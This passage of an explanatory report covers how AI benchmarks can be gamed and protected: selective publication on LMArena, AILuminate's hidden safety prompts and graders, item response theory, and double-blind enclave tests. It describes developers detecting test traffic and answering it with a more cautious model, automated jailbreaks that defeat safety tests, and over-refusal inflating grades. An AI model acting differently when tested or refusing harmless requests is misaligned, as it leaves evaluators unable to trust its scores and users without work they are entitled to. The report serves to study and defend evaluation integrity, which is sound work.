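Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes would give. Some variants will be lucky, and the developer publishes the luckiest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* ratings will on average be too high by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation:

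| Variants tested | Multiple | Expected excess with an error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

With 27 variants, the published rating is therefore about 20 points too high. (Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln *N*) for the multiple. This would give 26 points, because it is too high for numbers this small.)

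Twenty points can move a model many places in the ranking. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon led the main ranking in late November 2026 with 1,527 points. The model in fourth place had 1,511, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen shared 18th place with 1,490. Another 20 points would have put Hydrogen one point behind the fourth-place model, although voters would have preferred it only slightly more often.

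The calculation doesn't assume any leak. Even if every prompt is new, every vote is honest and each of the 27 ratings is a fair estimate, the published rating will be too high because the developer chose the highest. The same can happen with a private safety test if the developer may run it on many versions of a model and choose which result to publish. The effect would probably be smaller there, because similar models tend to pass and fail the same items, whereas on Arena each variant gets its own prompts and voters.

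#### When the variants differ

In practice some variants are better than others, so a high score partly reflects quality. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is still 10. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the highest of 27 will on average be 45 points above the mean. The real share of this lead is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%. So the chosen model is about 36 points better than the average variant, and its rating is only 9 points too high.

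Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias. In their example, with 50 variants, a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, they put the lead at about 56 points, but some 90% of that would be real. The lead is still an unfair advantage over a developer who can test only one model. The real part reflects a better ability to win votes on this site, which may not make the model more useful elsewhere.

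#### When the chosen model is tested again

A variant that was lucky in its first test is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the second, so a rating based only on new votes has no upward bias. If the site keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the bias shrinks as the old votes become a smaller share of the total. In the example with equal variants, it falls from 20 points to 10 after 1,200 new votes and to 2 after a total of 10,800 new votes.

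Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators object that the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals do overlap, and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because identical models get different ratings by chance and a developer who sees both can publish the higher one.

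### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Private tests also give a developer data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's contests. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

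LMArena replied that an early version of the study had put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement was mostly about labels. The study counts 41 fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from other open models, and the two categories together come to 38.6%.

The study's most striking comparison is weaker evidence. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in as many as 34% of the contests the researchers collected in a day, while the highest figure for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. These daily maximums come from samples of only 100 to about 200 contests, so they are too high for the same reason that the best of 27 ratings is. There was probably a real difference, but a smaller one.

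To find out what the data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, with different shares from Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
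| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, did not improve. The training made the model better at the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write, without adding to its general knowledge.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the site. This objection to the size of the gain is fair, because although ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, that agreement might not hold for models trained on Arena data. Training on Arena data still seems likely to help somewhat on the site, since the prompts come from the same visitors.

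### The operators' reply and the rules since

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also argued that private tests help developers find the model people like best, which benefits users too.

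The two sides disagreed less about the selection effect than they seemed to. LMArena estimated that it inflates a score by about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that the inflation fades as new votes arrive. The multiple in the table above gives 14 points for the same case. LMArena was right to reject the study's headline figure of 100 points, which came from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose themselves. The study is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another.

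The site has changed several rules since then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records most of them:

- In July 2025 it tightened its existing filter for repeated prompts, which now removes about 10% of votes. It also revised its weighting so that contests between models that appear often count for less.
- Since September 2025 it has marked a rating as "preliminary" if the votes come from an anonymous test before release. The mark stays until the model has enough fresh votes.
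- It keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models hardly appeared any more, while the site listed only 47 as retired.

A developer that wants a published score shortly before general release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out this rule, which addresses the Maverick problem.

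Under the latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, however, developers may still test several variants before release, with no fixed limit on the number. They get the results privately and may withdraw a model during the test. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to collect 2,000 fresh votes after release if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously but requires only "enough" votes.

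Arena now also has a financial interest in keeping developers happy. It sells them detailed analyses of how their models perform, and The Next Web (2026) reports that its annualised revenue from this service and similar work for other companies had reached $100 million by June. Bansal and Maini warned about this kind of tie between evaluators and the companies whose models they rank. There is no evidence that paying customers get better ratings, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data left out the private tests, so outsiders couldn't use it to check for selective publication.

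### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a public register of every submission. The developer would register each variant before its first vote, and the site would publish the number of variants when one of them joined the ranking. Readers could then estimate how much luck might have added to its score. A developer might not want rivals to know how many models it is working on. The register wouldn't need to include tests with the developer's own paid raters, because a model that was lucky with those raters is no more likely to be lucky with Arena's visitors.

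Singh and colleagues want the site to go further and publish every result permanently, including those of variants that the developer abandons. This would stop developers from hiding bad scores. It would also expose unfinished products, so some developers might stop submitting them, and visitors would lose the chance to try new models early. The site could reduce this risk by publishing the scores under code names. The researchers also suggest limiting developers to, for example, three variants at a time. With three equally good variants and an error of 10 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The limit would have to cover successive batches as well.

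Retesting the chosen model takes few extra votes. Testing 27 variants with 1,200 votes each takes 32,400 votes, and retesting the winner with another 1,200 adds less than 4%. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 4,800 new votes. Delay is a bigger problem, because developers want a score to announce on launch day and the public's votes arrive afterwards. Arena compromises by marking the rating "preliminary", but the rating may then be least reliable when it gets the most attention. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings in four specialised rankings, using only votes cast since the start of that month.

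New votes can correct a rating that was high by chance, but a version that a developer has tuned to visitors' taste, as Meta did with the experimental Maverick, will keep its high rating if visitors really do prefer it. The site also has to check that the model it ranked is the one people can use, and a new test of the released model is stronger evidence of that than a written promise from the developer.

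## AILuminate: keeping a hidden safety test usable for years

Arena gets new questions from its visitors every day, but a safety test needs questions about particular dangers and a consistent way to mark the responses. Somebody therefore has to write the questions, keep them hidden and replace them as they become less useful. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and researchers, is trying to do this with AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests.

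### Prompts, graders and grades

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0. It has 12 hazard categories:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Dependent on context: sexual content and specialized advice.

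Each item is a single prompt, and the chatbot responds once. MLCommons chose three main suppliers from more than 25 candidates to produce the prompts. In half of the prompts, the user openly asks for something harmful, and in the other half the user adds a simple excuse, such as being an AI-safety researcher.

MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can test their own models on one of them, the practice set. Anyone can download a tenth of it, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. The other, the official set, is hidden, and only MLCommons runs it. MLCommons also has a reserve set for later use.

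The grader is a group of language models that jointly mark each response as violating or not. MLCommons trained some of them on responses that three people had labelled. It keeps the models and the rule for combining their outputs secret, because a developer could otherwise build the grader into its chatbot and block every response it would mark as violating.

A response can pass AILuminate without being correct or useful. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, the grader checks for a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot can recommend the wrong dose of a drug and pass if it adds that the user should ask a doctor. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges that a chatbot would also pass if it refused every request.

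MLCommons publishes a grade for each category and one overall. Most grades compare the chatbot's share of violating responses with that of a reference system:

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

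MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and using the worse of their scores. "Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small open model. MLCommons also calls this the minimum acceptable level of safety, but the calculation doesn't include a limit on how much harm is acceptable, so a dangerous chatbot could still get a "Good" if the small open models were all dangerous.

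The grader's errors also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. They argue that this hardly changes the grades because it happens to the reference models too, but the errors cancel only in part. Suppose a chatbot really violates the rules 0.2% of the time and the reference 1.0%. The ratio is 0.2, which earns a "Very Good". If the grader also flags 1% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 1.2% and 2.0%. The ratio is then 0.6, so the chatbot gets only a "Good", and even a perfectly safe chatbot could not reach "Excellent".

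AILuminate doesn't test models against expert attackers who keep changing their prompts until one works. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval automated this process, and its attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, and that every model tested did worse against prompts written to defeat its safeguards.

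### Comparing practice and hidden scores

Because the practice and official sets come from the same pool, a chatbot should do about equally well on both. If it does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably trained it on those prompts.

Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses to 0.5% of the practice prompts and 1.0% of the hidden ones, or 60 against 120. The standard error of the difference is 0.11 percentage points, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. In a single category, the same rates would mean 5 violations against 10, which is only 1.3 standard errors. (The true errors are somewhat larger, because suppliers could write several variants of one prompt.)

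According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can take the practice test offline with an open grader or online with the private one. Only the online result is comparable with the official score, because the private grader produces both.

Equal scores on the practice and hidden prompts don't show that a developer played fair. It could train its chatbot to refuse anything related to the 12 categories, which would raise both scores. MLCommons discourages this and may exclude a developer that does it. Training on the practice prompts could raise both scores equally, as happened with the two halves of MuSR. The hidden prompts may also have leaked. MLCommons tests closed models through an API or a hosting service, so a developer that runs its own model can receive all 12,000 hidden prompts in the first official test.

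The reserve set can help detect that last problem. If a chatbot does better on the official prompts than on equally difficult reserve prompts, the official ones have probably leaked. However, the reserve prompts are no longer secret once MLCommons sends them to the developer.

Outsiders can't make either comparison because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit developers from publishing practice results. MLCommons asks developers to contact it privately if their practice and official grades differ a lot. It could publish that difference next to each official grade without revealing any prompts.

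### BenchRisk's score for longevity

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks. The paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it and 196 precautions against these failures. Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity that the researchers estimate between 0 and 1. Each precaution reduces one or both.

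For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. If the benchmark's owner restricts this, the likelihood falls by 70%. The risk then drops from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), and the benchmark receives the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

One of the areas is longevity, or how well a benchmark is protected against losing its value over time. AILuminate scored 75, the highest of 26 benchmarks. A privately held version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI came second with 52, and none of the others scored above 28. MMLU scored 11 and GSM8K scored 5. MLCommons reports a median of 5, although the rounded scores in the paper give 5.5.

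BenchRisk is less independent of AILuminate than MLCommons claims. Six of BenchRisk's 11 authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper, including Sean McGregor, BenchRisk's first author. BenchRisk's list of failures began with problems that people at MLCommons had found in an earlier version of their safety test and built AILuminate to fix. A benchmark will naturally do well on a checklist developed alongside it, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they scored first. The developers of three benchmarks, apparently including AILuminate, also entered their own answers. BenchRisk's team scored the rest from public documents, which tends to give lower scores.

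Shared authors don't guarantee a high score, though. BBQ, a test for social bias, also shares an author with BenchRisk and scored 0 for longevity. AILuminate has precautions that most of the others lack, such as hidden prompts and a secret grader, so it probably deserves to rank above them. But its score of 75 measures precautions, and nobody yet knows how long the test will last. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with actual progress on only seven benchmarks, which they consider far too few to draw a conclusion.

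Hiding a test's questions may not prevent overfitting. The private ARC-AGI test's creators suspect that competitors had overfitted to it after about 10,000 evaluations over four years. Competitors couldn't see the questions, but they could keep whichever changes raised their scores.

### Secrecy against openness

Researchers need the questions to reproduce a result, but publishing them shortens the test's useful life. BetterBench, a 2024 checklist for benchmark quality, gives credit for making the test data accessible, while BenchRisk gives credit for keeping it from developers. McGregor and colleagues expected the two systems to conflict on longevity but found no significant relationship between the two sets of scores in any area.

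Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find, as happened with FrontierMath. AILuminate has this problem too, because a developer that gets a bad grade can't see which responses failed.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) and publishing its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They follow the example of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

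Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need even stricter secrecy than the SAT does, because a developer can record every question, while a student remembers only a few.

AILuminate follows part of this advice. MLCommons publishes the hazard definitions, the marking rules and the grade thresholds. But it lacks an equivalent of the SAT's studies of university grades, a study that would show whether chatbots with better grades cause less harm in real use. Ghosh and colleagues write that they did not develop the hazard categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

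### What an item can still measure

A prompt can stay secret and still become useless, because every new chatbot handles it safely. Item response theory, a statistical method from school and professional exams, measures how useful each item still is. It describes a model by a trait *t*, in this case its tendency to respond safely, and an item by two numbers. The location *b* is the trait level at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination *a* is how sharply that chance rises around *b*. Then:

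*P* = chance of a safe response = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

The information is how much one response helps to pin down *t*. It is greatest when the evaluator can't predict the result. Adding up the information from all the items gives the precision of the whole test, since the standard error of *t* is about 1 divided by the square root of that sum. For items with *a* = 1.5:

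| *P* | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 178 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 494 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 2,268 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | about 44,500 |

A chatbot that violates the rules in 1% of its responses has an average *P* of 0.99, so most of the 12,000 prompts give almost no information about it. The test measures such a chatbot mainly through the few prompts that still cause violations.

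*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the method can still separate models with high scores. On one safety benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and their estimated trait values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But test items give very little information at that level, so small differences in the estimates could easily be due to chance.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, though not AILuminate. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough to recover the full score when a program chose each item according to the model's earlier responses. Short tests like this would expose far fewer hidden prompts to each developer. But the program would keep choosing the same few informative prompts, so the evaluator would have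 to limit how often it uses each one.

The researchers also found that a single trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three traits, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. AILuminate tests only for harmful responses, so a good grade may partly reflect excessive caution.

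Estimating *a* and *b* requires results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items in the benchmark AdvBench. In the other half, these items had only 28% of the discrimination estimated from the first. A statistical correction raised this to 68%.

An evaluator can't estimate the statistics of items in a reserve set without giving them to models, which could leak them. It can avoid a leak by running open models on its own computers. But those models may fail on different prompts from the best closed models, so the estimates would be rougher.

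### Comparing scores after rotation

When an evaluator replaces easy prompts with harder ones, scores change even if the models don't. For example, if every prompt has *a* = 1.5, a chatbot with *t* = 1 gives violating responses to 1.1% of old prompts with a location of −2 and 4.7% of new prompts with a location of −1. A reader who compared the two versions would think the chatbot had become four times as dangerous.

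Linking items prevent this mistake. They are prompts that appear in both versions, and the evaluator uses them as follows:

1. It estimates *t*, *a* and *b* for the new version from the models that have taken it. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and is usually the average of those models.
2. It compares the locations of the linking items in the two versions. Suppose they now seem 0.5 lower on average. The prompts are the same, so the newer models must be safer on average by 0.5, which has moved the zero point.
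3. It adds 0.5 to every new value of *t* and *b*. The linking items are then back in their old places, and the new prompts and models are on the old scale. (If the spread of the linking items has changed as well, the evaluator also has to rescale the values.)

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends a shared scale for comparing systems across versions of a benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the same principle within a single set of results. It fixes the item statistics, then re-estimates the models using only the items that are still hard.

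Linking items are also the oldest items in the test, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If newer models have trained on them, the items will seem too easy, the evaluator will add too much to the scores, and every new model will look safer than it is. A more reliable method is to keep copies of some open models and run them on both versions of the test. The copies don't change, so any difference in their results must come from the prompts or the grader.

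AILuminate's grades are already roughly adjusted in this way, because they compare each chatbot with reference models tested on the same prompts. If new prompts doubled every violation rate, the ratio between the chatbot's rate and the reference rate would stay the same. But Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve as better small models come out, so an unchanged chatbot could drop from "Very Good" to "Good". MLCommons therefore allows comparisons only between results from the same version and language.

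### The stewardship system

In April 2026 MLCommons announced a plan to maintain AILuminate, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. Its main parts are:

- Item statistics. MLCommons will use item response theory and related measures to find prompts that no longer separate models or that duplicate others.
- Rotation. Reserve prompts will replace the worn-out ones when the statistics call for it, rather than on fixed dates.
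- Rebalancing. After each change, software will recalculate the balance of hazard categories, difficulty and language. Any gap becomes an order for new prompts.
- Contributor checks. Staff, volunteers from member organisations, members of the public and paid specialists will all be able to write prompts once they have qualified.
- Human review. Qualified people will judge responses that the grader is unsure about, and MLCommons will track how much of the prompt set people have checked.
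- Records of origin. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when, how and why MLCommons included it.

In April MLCommons was still building the first working components, and a paper with the technical details had not yet come out. The hidden and practice sets, the private grader and the official test were already in use, and the reserve set existed. Version 1.0 also had human review, but only where someone thought it necessary.

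MLCommons describes all 24,000 existing prompts as human-written, but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce data. Suppliers had to declare any such use for each prompt, so MLCommons's records should show whether language models helped write any of them. This matters because a model may have an advantage on prompts that a related model wrote.

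Using statistics to choose which prompts to replace works better for a ranking than for a safety test. If every chatbot refuses to help make nerve gas, that prompt doesn't help rank them, but an auditor still wants to know whether the next model complies. Replacing all such prompts would also raise the violation rate with each version of the test. MLCommons could avoid both problems by keeping a core set of basic prompts in every version and reporting the results on them separately.

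More contributors will make the prompts more varied, but more people will then know what is in the hidden set, including volunteers from companies whose models are tested. MLCommons also plans to send its prompts through channels agreed with each developer, since thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger the developer's abuse filters. The developer can then identify the test traffic and could record the prompts or answer them with a more cautious model. A 2026 pilot ran AILuminate inside encrypted hardware to try to keep the prompts from the developer.

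### What a lasting audit benchmark needs

An evaluator that tests closed models through an API should decide in advance how many times each developer may receive each item. Every official AILuminate test currently uses all 12,000 hidden prompts. If MLCommons instead drew 1,000 at random for each test, a developer would have received only about half the set after eight tests. The results would be less precise. At a violation rate of 1%, the standard error would rise from 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, although choosing more informative prompts could recover some of that precision.

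The budget determines how many replacements the evaluator needs. Replacing a quarter of the hidden set each year would take 3,000 new prompts per language, or 250 in each category. If reviewers rejected a third of the drafts, as Scale AI did for GSM1k, contributors would need to write 4,500. MLCommons has versions in English, French and Chinese, so the work and cost would triple unless it translated the prompts, and translations need checking too.

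Keeping a hidden safety test usable takes steady funding for as long as anyone uses it. If a grant pays only for the first version, people will end up relying on old prompts. The funders also shouldn't own the questions. AILuminate is better protected than FrontierMath in this respect, because MLCommons owns all the prompts that its suppliers write.

Every score should be published with the versions of the prompts, the grader and the system tested. MLCommons already treats a chatbot with a new system prompt (its standing instructions) as a different system, and developers must label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. A new grader can change scores as much as new prompts can. MLCommons keeps the chatbots' responses, so it could regrade old ones with a new grader and publish both results.

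Scoring errors need a similar routine. Developers can question an official score by email, but complaints alone won't catch every error, because developers can't easily dispute a verdict on a response they can't see and have little reason to report an undeserved pass. Independent reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement could check a random sample of passes and failures after each round. The evaluator would then correct the affected scores and publish the number of errors.

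The evaluator should also set its rules for retiring items and versions of the test before it knows whom they will favour. It should withdraw any item that has leaked, duplicates another, or contains an error that can't be fixed. It should withdraw a whole version when models do clearly better on the official prompts than on matched reserve prompts, or when the score no longer helps anyone make a decision. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 "legacy" tests, including MMLU-Pro and older versions of tests that the firm still uses.

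Publishing retired items would let outsiders look for mistakes and check the grader's verdicts, though only after the test was over. It would also give developers practice material for the next version, so the evaluator should first test whether training on the old items raises scores on the new ones. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the data from its face-recognition tests secret even after an evaluation. This is safer for the next test but leaves outsiders with less to check.

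### The industry's part in running the test

Developers are closely involved in AILuminate. Staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other organisations have taken part in the working group, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The group chose the hazard categories by consensus. The project depends on sponsors. For the first published results, MLCommons selected the vendors of greatest public interest and let sponsors choose to be included. Under a later policy, it notifies developers before testing their systems and offers them a practice test first.

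This has advantages. Engineers from these companies know how chatbots fail, and developers are more likely to accept a test they helped design. Without their cooperation, MLCommons would also find it hard to send thousands of dangerous prompts to closed models. Its board includes academics as well as large and small companies, and the working group is open to anyone.

But a group that decides by consensus will find it hard to adopt a rule that its largest members would fail. Version 1.0 has limits that are convenient for developers. It includes no expert attackers or long conversations, ignores the accuracy of medical advice, and sets most grades by comparison with other models. These limits all have innocent explanations, such as cost, and there is no evidence that companies pushed for them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that there was no period for public comment.

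MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to its directors' legal duties, its open process and its outside prompt suppliers. It also argues that developers have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. This argument is weak because MLCommons promotes the grades as a guide for buyers, and a company can profit from a good grade long before anyone discovers it was undeserved.

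Developers should be able to comment on the hazard definitions and report suspected errors. They should not write or review hidden prompts or choose which of their models MLCommons tests. They also should not vote on when to retire a version, because a company that has just received a bad grade has the most to gain from retiring it.

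## The 2026 double-blind pilot: testing a closed model without giving its developer the questions

MLCommons holds back a reserve set of AILuminate prompts, but a developer can read any prompt that reaches its API. An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Evaluators can download the weights of open-weight models and test them in private. Developers of closed models rarely risk sharing theirs, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

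In a 2026 pilot, Google and four partners ran a closed model on secret prompts inside encrypted hardware. They call this a double-blind evaluation because the developer can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the underlying problem as one of mutual privacy, in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. Developers want to protect their weights, designs and training methods, and evaluators want to protect their test items and sometimes their scoring methods.

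By that definition, an ordinary benchmark run is an easy case. The developer doesn't need to read the items and receives them only because it runs the model. If the model ran somewhere that neither side could look into, the evaluator could keep the items private and the developer could keep the model private. An audit that depends on training data or internal records is harder because the auditor needs to see private information.

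### Promises not to keep the prompts

Until now, evaluators of closed models have mostly relied on contracts and no-logging rules that commit the developer to not storing the prompts. In Google's announcement of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that these safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Evaluators can't check whether this is true. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that anyone outside the company could verify it. They also point out that evaluators have little power to insist on better terms, because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

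The creators of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, kept their fully private set of puzzles away from OpenAI's API rather than rely on such a promise. They tested the company's o3 model on a "semi-private" set instead.

A contract deters deliberate cheating only if someone might discover the cheating. It also can't prevent accidents, such as an engineer leaving logging on and a colleague later adding the log to the training data. But it costs little, works for a model of any size and lets the evaluator test the same service that customers use.

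### Five ways to run a private test

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a proposal from Microsoft Research India, set out five arrangements for a private test and built software that supports all of them. They timed the last three on Llama2-7B, a small open model:

| Arrangement | Who else can read the items | Who else can read the weights | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model behind an API | The developer | Nobody | Not timed |
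| The evaluator runs an open model | Nobody | Everyone | Not timed |
| A trusted third party runs the test | The third party | The third party | 0.0530 seconds |
| The test runs in a secure enclave | Nobody, if the enclave works | Nobody, if the enclave works | 0.0535 seconds |
| Both sides compute the result jointly with cryptography | Nobody | Nobody | 12.3 seconds |

NIST's programme, in which the agency runs volunteered models on blind data, is close to the third arrangement. That arrangement is simple, but it requires someone both sides trust with their secrets.

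In the last arrangement, the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and work out the score together, without either side learning the other's input. The protection is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on a chip maker. But at these speeds, the 5,153 items in the Llama test would take about 17.6 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the computers would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data instead of 26. Both sides also have to know the model's design, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol honestly. *2cVM* (Thijsman et al., 2026) still describes such methods as several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing.

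That makes an enclave the more practical choice for a large closed model. Rajore and colleagues showed that the method is fast enough, but they used only public models and datasets, so they did not test whether a company would trust the method with its weights.

### How an enclave and its attestation work

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. An enclave also keeps the data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside the chip that does the computing. A cloud company's staff who looked through the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip makes a new key whenever the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

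The user also needs to know which software is running in there, because a program inside the enclave can read everything and could send it out. Remote attestation provides a signed record of the software. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes it as a way for users to verify that their program is running unmodified in a genuine enclave. It works like this:

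1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
2. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints together with a random number from the user, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
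4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect.
5. If everything matches, the user sends the data through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open.

A matching fingerprint shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. To check that, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. The easiest way to confirm this is with a reproducible build, which lets anyone build an identical copy, with the same fingerprint, from the public source. One honest person who gets a different fingerprint can then expose a substitution.

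These measures protect one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has two customers who don't fully trust each other either. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could run a short program in an enclave that takes both balances, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each would read the program and check its fingerprint before entering a balance.

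In a model test, the developer's software for running the model and the evaluator's scoring method may both be secret. Each side can black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The other side can't read the hidden parts but has good reason to believe they can't send anything out.

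### The procedure

The pilot used PySyft, a program for working with other people's private data, made by the non-profit OpenMined. Trask and colleagues describe a test in roughly these steps:

1. The developer provides a mock interface, a fake model that accepts prompts and returns answers in the same format as the real one. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code. If the model has a standard interface, the two sides can skip this step.
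2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both sides request the signed fingerprints and check them.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code. Everything travels over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code, sees confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and approves the run.
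6. The enclave runs the test once it has both approvals.
7. It releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, or to both. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the data, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

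Neither side had secrets to protect in the pilot, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data was five rows from a public set of biology questions. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide.

In the 2026 pilot, both sides used private material. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the hardware was a single Nvidia H100 GPU (a chip for running AI models) in Google's cloud, alongside an Intel processor with encrypted memory. There were two tests:

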